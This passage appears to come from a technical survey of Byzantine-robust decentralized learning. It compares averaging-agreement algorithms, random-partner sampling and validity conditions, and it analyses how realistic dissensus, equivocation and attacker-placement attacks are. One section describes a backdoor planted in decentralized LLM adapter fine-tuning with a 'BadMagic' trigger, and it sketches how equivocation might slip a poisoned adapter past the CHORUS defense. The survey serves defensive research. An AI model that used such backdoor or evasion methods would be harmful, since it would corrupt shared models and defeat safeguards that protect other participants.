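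El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that solving this problem is equivalent to training a model together. To train, the peers run a solution twice in each round. They first run it on their gradients, with N growing as the logarithm of the round number, and take a step along the result. Then they run it on their models with N = 1, which keeps small differences between their steps from accumulating. The honest peers' models end up as close together as the peers want, and the mean gradient at the average of those models shrinks to a length of about CK. K is the largest possible difference between two honest peers' gradients at the same model, so one honest peer with unusual data can make K large.

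Conversely, peers with a training method can use it to average their lists x_j. Peer j uses ‖θ − x_j‖²/2 as its error at θ, so its gradient is θ − x_j. Any two peers' gradients then differ by the distance between their lists, so K equals Δ. The mean gradient is θ minus the mean list, so a method that shrinks the norm of that gradient to CK finds a θ within CΔ of the mean list.

Limits on averaging agreement are therefore also limits on training. In an asynchronous network, no algorithm works with 3f or fewer peers, and C can't be much below 2f/h, where h is the number of honest peers. For example, suppose 85 honest peers hold 0, ten hold 1, and five Byzantine peers report 0. A peer can wait for only 95 of the 100 values, counting its own, because the other five might never arrive. If the attackers delay five of the 1s, the peers at 0 receive ninety 0s and five 1s. Those five 1s could be the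 Byzantine values, so the peers at 0 must stay there, and the peers at 1 must move to 0 to agree with them. The honest peers' mean falls from 0.105 to 0, although no peer sent conflicting messages.

### Minimum-diameter averaging

The first of El-Mhamdi and colleagues' two algorithms lets Byzantine peers equivocate. Each peer collects a fixed number of models, q, including its own. It checks every group of q − f of them, picks the group with the smallest diameter and adopts that group's average. The peers then exchange the results and repeat.

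Take the earlier example of honest peers at 0, 2, 8 and 10 and one Byzantine peer, with every message arriving on time. The attacker sends −1 to the lower pair and 11 to the upper pair. Each lower peer now has −1, 0, 2, 8 and 10 and needs a group of four:

| Value left out | Diameter of the other four | Average |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10 | 5 |
| 0, 2 or 8 | 11 | – |
| 10 | 9 | 2.25 |

Each lower peer leaves out the honest 10 and moves to 2.25. By symmetry, the upper peers move to 7.75. Every peer has accepted a value from outside the honest range, but the honest diameter has still fallen from 10 to 5.5. It will at least halve in the next round, whatever the attacker sends. With the median, conflicting messages could keep the two pairs 6 apart forever.

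The proof uses two facts. The chosen group is never wider than the honest models, because a group of honest models was also available. Any two peers' groups also share at least one honest model, so the Byzantine values they include can be at most 2Δ apart. When all messages arrive on time, one exchange multiplies the diameter by at most 3f/h, which is below 1 if there are at least 4f + 1 peers.

That means just under a quarter of peers can be Byzantine, more than the fifth that CS+ tolerates on a complete graph. But the two guarantees are about different distances: CS+ shrinks the average squared distance from the old honest mean, while minimum-diameter averaging shrinks the largest distance between honest peers.

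In an asynchronous network the algorithm needs at least 6f + 1 peers, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues show how it fails with 6f. Suppose five honest peers hold −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1, and f is 1. The attacker delays one of the 1s on its way to the two peers at −1 and sends them −1.96. They then have −1.96, −1, −1, 0 and 1, and the tightest group of four, which leaves out the 1, averages −0.99. Doing the reverse to the peers at 1 means the diameter falls only from 2 to 1.98. The attacker can make this decrease as small as it likes by sending values closer to −2 and 2.

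### How many rounds and how much drift

Agreement also becomes slow as the number of Byzantine peers approaches the limit. With 100 peers in an asynchronous network, one exchange multiplies the honest diameter by at most 0.22 if five peers are Byzantine, and by at most 0.94 if 16 are. By the thousandth training round, agreement on the gradients requires N = 10. The formula for the number of exchanges gives 10 in that round with five Byzantine peers and 130 with 16, including the exchanges for the models.

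Every exchange also gives attackers another chance to move the mean. The drift stays bounded because each shift is at most a fixed fraction of the current diameter, which keeps shrinking.

The second algorithm tolerates more attackers, but it uses reliable broadcast to prevent equivocation rather than tolerate it. Peers also relay what they have accepted until any two honest peers have at least n − f models in common. Each peer then applies the trimmed mean. Unlike DFL-C, the algorithm doesn't need a final vote on a common set of models, and repeated exchanges remove the remaining differences.

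| | Minimum-diameter averaging | Reliable broadcast and trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Peers needed, asynchronous | 6f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| Peers needed, synchronous | 4f + 1 | 2f + 1 |
| General formula for C, asynchronous | about 3f/h when f is small | 4f/√h |
| C with 100 peers, five Byzantine | 0.21 | 2.05 |

The second algorithm gains resilience at the expense of accuracy. In the last row, its guarantee allows the mean to move by up to twice the largest distance between honest models, compared with a fifth of that distance for minimum-diameter averaging.

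El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured training speed, not resistance to attacks. With ten peers holding similar data, minimum-diameter averaging made training at most 1.7 times slower than plain averaging, while the second algorithm made it more than ten times slower. The number of groups of peers that minimum-diameter averaging must compare grows exponentially with the number of peers. With 16 attackers among 100 peers, each peer would have to compare more than 10^16 groups.

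### Momentum and nearest neighbors

Nearest-neighbor averaging avoids this search because each peer compares the other models only with its own. El-Mhamdi and colleagues state that this variant needs at least 7f + 1 peers.

*Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) builds a training method called MoNNA on the same rule. It works on a complete graph, and with enough exchanges per gradient step it needs only slightly more than 5f peers. Part of the improvement comes from sending models by signed echo broadcast, a relative of reliable broadcast that stops a peer from giving different models to different recipients. If two honest peers both keep a Byzantine peer's model, they keep the same one, so in the proof it cancels out of the difference between their averages. If the two versions could differ, the same counting would require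 more than 7f peers.

MoNNA therefore belongs with the defenses that prevent conflicting messages. Its peers still disagree, because each one averages the models it has received as soon as it has enough, and these may differ from peer to peer.

The other ingredient is momentum, which He and colleagues also use with ClippedGossip. Each peer steps along m, the running average of its gradients g:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g

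With β = 0.99, as in the experiments, random noise in m has about 1/200 the variance of the noise in a single gradient. But momentum complicates the proof, because differences between models create differences between running averages, which push the models further apart. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a small enough step size limits both differences.

With one exchange per gradient step, the guarantee covers up to one Byzantine peer in 11. The average squared gradient at every honest peer's own model falls to the order of (f/n)ζ², the best possible order even with a trusted server. But the constant is large, so the theorem's formula gives a remaining error of about 134ζ² with one Byzantine peer in 100 and about 33 million ζ² with one in 11. Peers need several exchanges per step to tolerate a Byzantine fraction close to one fifth. For 15 Byzantine peers among 100, the proof uses nine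 exchanges.

In tests on CIFAR-10 images with 16 peers, three of them Byzantine, MoNNA almost matched attack-free training under four attacks. ClippedGossip did about as well when the attackers trained on wrong labels, but its accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, under two of the other three attacks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' method stayed near 10% under all four, and Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that it lacks momentum. MoNNA used one exchange per step, a setting in which its theorem covers only one attacker among 16, so it withstood more attackers than the theorem guarantees. None of the attacks was a dissensus attack, and MoNNA's broadcast would have blocked conflicting messages anyway.

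### Random partners

In every method so far in this section, all peers send models to one another. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) introduces RPEL, which avoids this. In each round, after its gradient step, each peer picks a new random sample of s others, requests their models, and combines them with its own using a robust rule.

A dumbbell graph is vulnerable because the same two peers always connect its clusters. If each peer instead draws a new random sample of peers every round, no such bottleneck lasts. Suppose 90 of 100 peers are honest and split into two groups of 45, and each pulls 15 models per round. The chance that a given honest peer receives no model from the other group in a given round is about 1 in 25,000.

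Byzantine peers in this setting know everything, including who has requested their models, and can send each requester a different one. But they cannot choose whom to reach, because peers pull models from each other. If peers pushed models instead, a Byzantine peer could flood every honest peer in every round. Pulling does let a Byzantine peer delay its answer, but RPEL assumes a synchronous network, where honest peers always answer in time, so a late answer identifies the sender as Byzantine.

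The sample size matters because one unlucky draw can give attackers the majority. With ten Byzantine peers among 100 and s = 15, a sample contains 1.5 of them on average. But 90 honest peers make 18,000 draws in 200 rounds, and El Mrini and colleagues find that the rule has to withstand seven Byzantine models among a peer's 16, counting its own. They call this share, 7/16 or 44%, the effective adversarial fraction. There is still about a 3% chance that some peer draws eight or more, which is at least half of its models.

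This fraction hardly depends on the size of the network, so s needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of peers. In their simulations with 100,000 peers, a tenth of them Byzantine, s = 30 kept an honest majority in every sample for 200 rounds. That takes 3 million messages per round, compared with 10 billion if every peer sends to every other. The chance of at least one Byzantine majority in such a run is still about 6.5%. The simple formula in their lemma would require s to be about 635 for 95% confidence, though it also keeps the effective fraction within a constant factor of the true one.

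The convergence theorem is harder to satisfy because it requires a rule whose squared error is less than a sixth of the variance among the honest models in the sample. No rule can achieve this if an eighth or more of the sample may be Byzantine, because an honest minority of that size would look exactly like the attackers. All the main experiments exceeded that level, with effective Byzantine fractions of 44% and 37.5% in the two tests on handwritten digits and 43% in a test on CIFAR-10 with 20 peers.

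RPEL still did well in all of them, under three attacks that tailored each message to the honest models its recipient had pulled. On CIFAR-10, with three Byzantine peers, pulling six models per round gave close to 75% accuracy, about the same as pulling all 19.

### Random partners against fixed graphs

El Mrini and colleagues also compared RPEL with CS+, ClippedGossip and geometric trimming on fixed random graphs with the same number of messages, under the "A Little Is Enough" and dissensus attacks. RPEL was more accurate, especially when each peer had few partners, and its advantage was most consistent for the worst-performing honest peer. A fixed graph can leave one peer surrounded by attackers for the whole run, while RPEL picks new partners each round, so a bad selection lasts only one round.

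The comparison favors RPEL in two ways. The dissensus attack exploits the gossip update, which the fixed-graph methods use and RPEL doesn't. The fixed-graph rules were also set to allow for as many Byzantine neighbors as RPEL might meet in its worst draw. With ten Byzantine peers among 100 and 15 neighbors each, that number would be seven, and CS+ would shorten nearly all the differences to the length of the 14th-longest of 15. But a fixed graph draws its neighbors only once, so allowing for five would usually be enough. The results suggest that changing partners helps, but an attack designed for random sampling and a better-tuned CS+ could narrow the gap.

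### Who is on the list?

Uniform sampling requires a complete list of members, a way for every peer to contact every other, and only one identity per member. If 10 of 100 peers were attackers and registered 90 extra identities, they would hold 100 of the 190 entries on the list, and a typical sample would contain a Byzantine majority.

He and colleagues ruled out this assumption for general graphs in their two-worlds argument, where an attacker invents a whole cluster. That argument doesn't apply to RPEL because RPEL assumes the list exists, but it provides no way to build one. The assumption is reasonable for a consortium of hospitals with known members, but much less so for an open network of volunteers. Sensors with short-range radios can't use random partners, and El Mrini and colleagues acknowledge that fixed-graph methods suit such networks better.

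Unlike fixed graphs, random sampling handles attackers who take over different peers in each round, as long as their total number stays within the limit.

### What approximate agreement gives up

With exact agreement, peers start every round from the same model. With approximate agreement, attackers can keep some distance between them throughout training. Suppose gradient steps add up to g to the honest diameter in each round, and one exchange then multiplies it by r. The diameter can settle at

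r g / (1 − r)

For minimum-diameter averaging among 100 asynchronous peers, this is 0.29g with five attackers and 16g with 16 attackers. More exchanges reduce it, but never to zero.

Peers may also agree on a value outside the convex hull of the honest inputs, the region those inputs span. Classical approximate agreement rules this out, but averaging agreement allows it. Suppose four honest peers hold 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the attacker sends −0.9 to all of them. Minimum-diameter averaging discards the honest 1 and returns −0.225, which is below every honest value.

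A validity condition is a rule about where outputs may lie. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) replaces the convex hull, which requires too many peers for large models, with the smallest ball that contains all honest models. Keeping the output inside this ball can also require a number of peers that grows with the number of parameters. If the output may lie up to c times the ball's radius from its center, an honest majority is enough, and the paper's best rule achieves a c below √2. Minimum-diameter averaging also satisfies this relaxed condition, but with a larger c. In the example above, its output is 1.45 radii from the center.

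An output that meets this condition is at most c + 1 radii from the honest mean, or about 2.4 radii for their best rule. An honest peer's model is never more than two radii from that mean. So in the worst case, the guarantee allows peers to agree on a model farther from the honest mean than any honest peer's starting model. These results are for a server that computes one output. For peers that agree only approximately, the bound would also have to include the remaining distance between their models.

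Validity conditions don't always keep the output near the honest mean. In *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) compare the output's distance from that mean with the unavoidable uncertainty about which models are honest. Strong validity, a common condition, requires the output to match the honest inputs only when those inputs are identical, so honest peers holding 100, 100 and 100.001 could agree on 0. Box validity, which keeps each parameter within the range of honest values, limits the error, but the limit grows with the square root of the number of parameters. The paper also states that the convex hull condition gives no limit, but this contradicts the box result because the hull always lies inside the box.

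Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues report that even rules that approximate the mean well did not train models well in their experiments, because extreme Byzantine values could still distort the result. One such value shifts almost every average the peers have to consider, which also shifts the point that looks like the best compromise.

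## How realistic are these attacks?

Most of these attacks assume a Byzantine peer that knows every honest model and every mixing weight. Raynal and colleagues make this assumption themselves but call it very unlikely to hold in practice. An ordinary participant sees only what its neighbors send. However, it can often see more by adding neighbors, and some attacks would work with less knowledge than their designers assumed.

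### What each attack needs

| Attack | Models | Mixing weights | Graph | Different message for each victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending back a noisy copy | The victim's | None | None | Yes |
| State override | The victim's and its honest neighbors' | The victim's | The victim's neighbors | Usually |
| Exclusion | The victim's and its honest neighbors' | The victim's | The victim's neighbors | If it has other neighbors |
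| Dissensus | The victim's and its honest neighbors' | The victim's | The victim's neighbors | Yes, with two or more victims |
| Spectral Heterogeneity | Every honest peer's | All | The whole honest graph | Yes |

Sending different messages to different neighbors is the easiest requirement to meet. Over the internet, unlike with broadcast radio, a peer normally has its own connection to each neighbor, so an attacker only has to change its software. None of the attack formulas require the attacker to be near a weak cut, but its position determines how much damage the attack can do.

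### What an ordinary peer can see

The attacker receives each neighbor's current model in every round, and it can get the other models it needs by also connecting to the victim's neighbors. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) point out in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* that current frameworks don't restrict who connects to whom, so an attacker can choose a victim and surround it.

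An attacker can also use these links to learn the mixing weights, since peers that use the Metropolis–Hastings rule tell their neighbors how many links they have. But each extra link can reduce the attacker's own weight. In a network of 1,000 peers, an attacker linked to all the others would get a weight of 1/1,000 from each. To cancel the influence of one honest neighbor with a weight of 1/5, it would have to send a model 200 times as far from the victim's model as the neighbor's is. Two colluding peers can avoid this problem if one collects the models and the other attacks using few links.

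Timing is a smaller obstacle. The formulas use the current round's models, so the attacker has to receive everyone else's messages before it sends its own. If it can't wait, it can use the previous round's models. In a test by Pasquini and colleagues, a state override based on these older models still controlled at least 98.7% of the victim's state. Using older models should also make little difference to a dissensus attack once training has settled, because the models then change little from round to round.

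An attacker may not need to know its neighbors' models. In the earlier training example, two peers had data that favored 0 and 10, and a dissensus attack with ε = 1 held their models 10 apart. Z could get the same result by sending its own model minus 10 to one peer and its own model plus 10 to the other in every round. A real model has many parameters, so Z would have to find a direction in which separating the peers hurts accuracy. If Z knows the honest models, it can work out which direction to use and how far to push. This knowledge matters most when a defense limits the length of each push.

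Z could also estimate how strongly the honest neighbors pull its victim, A, by observing how A's value changes. Suppose A holds 0, B holds 10, all weights are 1/3, and Z sends A's own value back to it. A moves to 3.33, from which Z can infer the pull even if it has no link to B. In training, A's gradient step would make this estimate less accurate.

No published experiment appears to test a dissensus attack with partial knowledge. The most careful tests, by Gaucher and colleagues, gave the attackers full knowledge of the honest models. The closest work on limited knowledge concerns other goals. In *DMPA*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that uses only the malicious participants' models and aims to lower accuracy, not to keep honest peers apart. It looks for the main pattern of correlation among those models, reverses the models and adds a correction based on that pattern.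 They report that, on complete, star and ring graphs, it consistently did more damage than older attacks.

A system can also hide models from attackers. In the *PoCQ* defense, a committee checks each update, and a shared ledger stores only hashes and summary statistics. *PoCQ* (2026) tests attacks that use every honest update, but notes that a real adversary would see only a committee-sized subset. Secure aggregation instead uses cryptography to reveal only the sum of several models. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026) shows that colluding peers can sometimes defeat this protection by treating the hidden models as unknowns in a system of linear equations, though they could recover exact gradients only at the start of training. Secure aggregation also makes defense harder, since honest peers can't easily filter models they can't see.

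### Working out the graph from the models

An attacker must know the shape of the whole honest graph to carry out the Spectral Heterogeneity attack or to search systematically for a weak cut. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* distinguishes between implementations in which a participant knows the identities of neighbors, only their number, or neither.

Peers' models contain clues about which peers are linked, because peers that average with each other tend to have similar models. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested how well an attacker could recover the links from these similarities in *From Models to Network Topologies*. They used six datasets, artificial graphs of 10 to 30 peers, and 27 real communication networks of 12 to 87 peers. For each pair of peers, the attacker measured either how well one peer's model performed on the other's data or whether the two models' parameters pointed in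 a similar direction. If it already knew some links, it trained a classifier on them. Otherwise, it trained a graph neural network on the similarities alone.

The table shows the range of average scores across the six datasets. F1 combines the share of real links that the attacker found with the share of its reported links that were real. AUC is the chance that the attacker ranked a linked pair above an unlinked one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

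| What the attacker has | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All models, all data, some links | 0.85–0.89 | 0.83–0.87 |
| All models, some links | 0.79–0.83 | 0.72–0.80 |
| All models, all data | 0.66–0.89 | 0.69–0.88 |
| All models only | 0.59–0.67 | 0.76–0.81 |

The F1 scores in the first two rows make the attack look stronger than it is. A simple classifier with the same information also had an F1 of about 0.80, even though its AUC was 0.5, no better than chance. An attacker with only the models had about the same AUC as one that also knew some links, and could recover much of the graph, but with many errors.

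In every test, the attacker had the models of all peers. A peer on a sparse graph usually has only some of them, a case Feng and colleagues leave to future work. Dissimilar data made inference harder, as did differential privacy, which adds random noise to the shared models. In a test with ten peers, differential privacy reduced F1 from 0.89 to 0.69.

### Choosing which peers to compromise

Gabrielli and Tolomei measured how much an attacker gains if it knows the graph and can choose its positions. In their main tests, 50 peers, five of them Byzantine, trained on handwritten digits for 30 rounds with plain averaging. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five peers out of 50, too many to try each one in training, so they scored each choice by

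Φ = (1/h) Σ_i Σ_k Σ_t (W^t)_ik

Here W is the matrix of mixing weights, and the entry (W^t)_ik is the weight with which peer k's model reaches peer i after t rounds of averaging. The sums run over the h honest peers i, the Byzantine peers k and the rounds t, so Φ measures the honest peers' average exposure to the Byzantine peers. The algorithm adds peers one at a time, always choosing the one that raises Φ the most, until it has five. It then swaps peers in and out until no swap raises Φ.

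The experiments used two attacks. In the first, each attacker added to its model a vector 64 times as long as its own first model, and all the attackers' vectors pointed in the same direction. In the second, a backdoor attack, each attacker put a white square on a fifth of its training images and labeled those images as 0, so that honest models would learn to read any digit with the square as a 0. The table compares results for random positions with results for positions the algorithm chose, averaged over five runs.

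| Graph | Accuracy lost, random | Accuracy lost, chosen | Backdoor success, random | Backdoor success, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of ten fully connected groups | 18.2 points | 21.2 points | 38.6% | 44.0% |
| The same groups with more links between them | 19.8 points | 20.8 points | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| A few hubs with many links | 14.1 points | 20.5 points | 19.7% | 59.5% |
| Five loose communities | 16.1 points | 21.3 points | 27.2% | 64.7% |
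| Small core, large periphery | 13.1 points | 20.8 points | 17.0% | 60.6% |
| Links between nearby peers | 15.2 points | 20.6 points | 32.3% | 48.9% |

The choice of attackers' positions mattered little where all peers had similar positions, but it more than tripled the backdoor's success on the graph with a small core. Most tests of defenses on sparse graphs place attackers at random or by hand, which can make a defense look safer than it is.

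Gabrielli and Tolomei showed that the attackers' positions in the network affect how well a backdoor works against BALANCE, in which each peer accepts only models close to its own. They used 20 peers, four of them Byzantine. With the attackers in the positions from the original BALANCE tests, the backdoor succeeded 39.2% of the time on a random graph and 16.0% on a ring. Moving them raised these rates to 99.8% and 82.4%. However, in these tests a neighbor's model could initially differ from the peer's own by up to 150% of its length, compared with 30% in the original paper's main settings. The comparison between positions is fair, but the success rates may not apply to BALANCE with its original settings.

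Each attacker in this study sent the same model to all its neighbors, so the results don't show where a dissensus attacker should go. A position with high exposure isn't necessarily a good one for splitting the network. On the dumbbell of twenty honest peers, a single attacker can keep the clusters apart if it is linked to the two peers that connect them. Two links placed at random have a 1 in 190 chance of reaching that pair, but an attacker that knows the graph and can choose its neighbors can link to both.

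### How large are the tests?

Most experiments on these attacks train small image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, usually with at most a few dozen simulated peers. The network in the placement study has only about 102,000 parameters. In the DFL-C tests by Li and colleagues, each peer ran its own program on its own machine, which is more realistic, but these tests were also small.

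Experiments in this field now include language models, but with a backdoor attack rather than equivocation or dissensus. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen3-8B, with 16 peers that each had three neighbors. The peers kept the main model fixed and exchanged only adapters, small sets of extra parameters of about 80 megabytes. One attacker trained its adapter to make the model refuse any request containing "BadMagic".

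Without a defense, the attacker's neighbors refused 48% to 63% of such requests on average, depending on the model and dataset. In the setting that the researchers tracked round by round, the attack had little visible effect for about ten rounds and then spread quickly. These results show that one peer can corrupt large language models through sparse gossip, but the attacker shared the same kind of poisoned adapter with all its neighbors and did not try to keep honest peers from reaching consensus.

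The CHORUS defense reduced refusals to at most 2.2%, but it made each run take three to four times as long. It might be vulnerable to equivocation, because all receivers of an adapter test it, pool their scores and reject it if a majority finds it suspicious. An attacker with three neighbors could send a poisoned adapter to one and clean adapters to the other two, whose votes would then clear the poisoned one. Each receiver also checks whether the adapter has memorized a refusal, which might still catch the poisoned one, but this test alone missed about 8% of poisoned adapters. The neighbors could detect the equivocation by comparing hashes of the adapters they received. CHORUS also requires peers to know the graph up to two links away, so a dissensus attacker would know who its victims' neighbors are.

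Forcing adapters apart might do more harm than the image tests suggest, because averaging two adapters can cancel the change that both make. An adapter contains two tables of numbers, and the change it makes to the model depends on their product. Suppose each table is a single number, and one peer has 1 and 1 while another has −1 and −1. Both products are 1, but averaging the tables gives 0 and 0, so the combined adapter does nothing. Biswas and colleagues measured refusals and loss but did not measure the distance between adapters.

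All of this evidence comes from experiments that the researchers controlled, not from live runs open to strangers. There has been little live activity to study in at least one area, decentralized reinforcement learning of language models. *Hail to the Thief* (2025), which covers attacks on this kind of training, mentions a few test deployments but no active system that pays its participants.

### Which training systems are exposed?

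Equivocation and dissensus directly threaten systems in which each peer keeps its own model and averages it with a few neighbors' models, including gossip-based training of adapters. Other designs have different weak points. In all-reduce, workers jointly add up their gradients and should all get the same total, so no lasting differences between their models should arise. But a dishonest worker responsible for part of the sum can distort it or, without checks, send different results to different workers. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, note that all-reduce still requires authenticated members and resistance to faulty ones. An honest coordinator prevents dissensus. Pipeline training splits one model into stages held by different workers, which pass intermediate results, called activations, to one another. *SENTINEL*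 (2026) tested this design with a language model of 0.6 billion parameters on 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious. Some small distortions that barely mattered in gradients severely disrupted training when attackers applied them to activations. In *RW-LoRA* (2026), a single adapter model travels from peer to peer, so there are no separate copies to keep apart, but whoever holds the model can alter it.

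### Attackers that can only change labels

Some attackers control their data but not the training software. For example, users who help train a content filter might mark harmful posts as safe. Their computers still follow the protocol and send every neighbor the same model, so these users can't equivocate. Peng and colleagues prove that plain weighted averaging can do better than robust rules in this case.

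Wrong labels have a limited effect on a gradient. Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned peer's gradient and the honest mean gradient, and let δ be the share of peers with poisoned labels. If G_H and G_P are the mean gradients of the honest and poisoned peers, the mean over everyone is

(1 − δ) G_H + δ G_P

The mean over all peers differs from the honest peers' mean, G_H, by at most δA, where δ is the fraction of peers that are poisoned and A is the furthest a poisoned peer's value can be from G_H. Plain gossip doesn't change the mean of all the models, so this bound is the same wherever the poisoned peers are in the graph. For example, suppose the values that best fit nine honest peers' data average 5, and the value that best fits one poisoned peer's data is −5. The network's mean settles at 4. The squared error is 1, which is δ²A² with δ = 0.1 and A = 10.

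The error of a robust rule depends on the poisoned share of each neighborhood, and the rule may also discard honest outliers. Plain averaging has an advantage only when honest peers have dissimilar data. When their data is similar, a robust rule can recognize the poisoned models and remove most of their effect, while plain averaging keeps all of it. Peng and colleagues found that, on the fan graph, plain averaging did best with very dissimilar data and robust rules did better with similar data. Both results also held for a larger network, ResNet-18, trained on photographs in 100 classes.

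The benefit of plain averaging also depends on the graph. In one of the graphs tested, the poisoned peer makes up a tenth of the network and at most a ninth of any neighborhood. Comparing the squares of these shares gives a theoretical difference of only 23%. The lower bound on the error of robust rules applies only to rules that exactly follow a unanimous honest majority, so it doesn't cover ClippedGossip.

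Plain averaging did best with dissimilar data even in a line network where the poisoned peer was the only connection between two groups of honest peers. This works because the poisoned peer still averages correctly and passes information between the groups. A Byzantine peer in the same place could cut the groups off from each other or send each one a different model.

The result concerns overall accuracy, and a backdoor can succeed without reducing it much. In the placement study, the backdoor attackers also changed only their own training data and sent everyone the same model. Under plain averaging, their backdoors still succeeded up to 65% of the time, and the attackers' positions mattered a great deal over the 30 rounds.

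Plain averaging is reasonable when participants can't alter the software, their data differ greatly, and the main concern is ordinary labeling errors or crude sabotage. Participants who run their own software can send false or conflicting models, so this argument for plain averaging no longer holds in that case.
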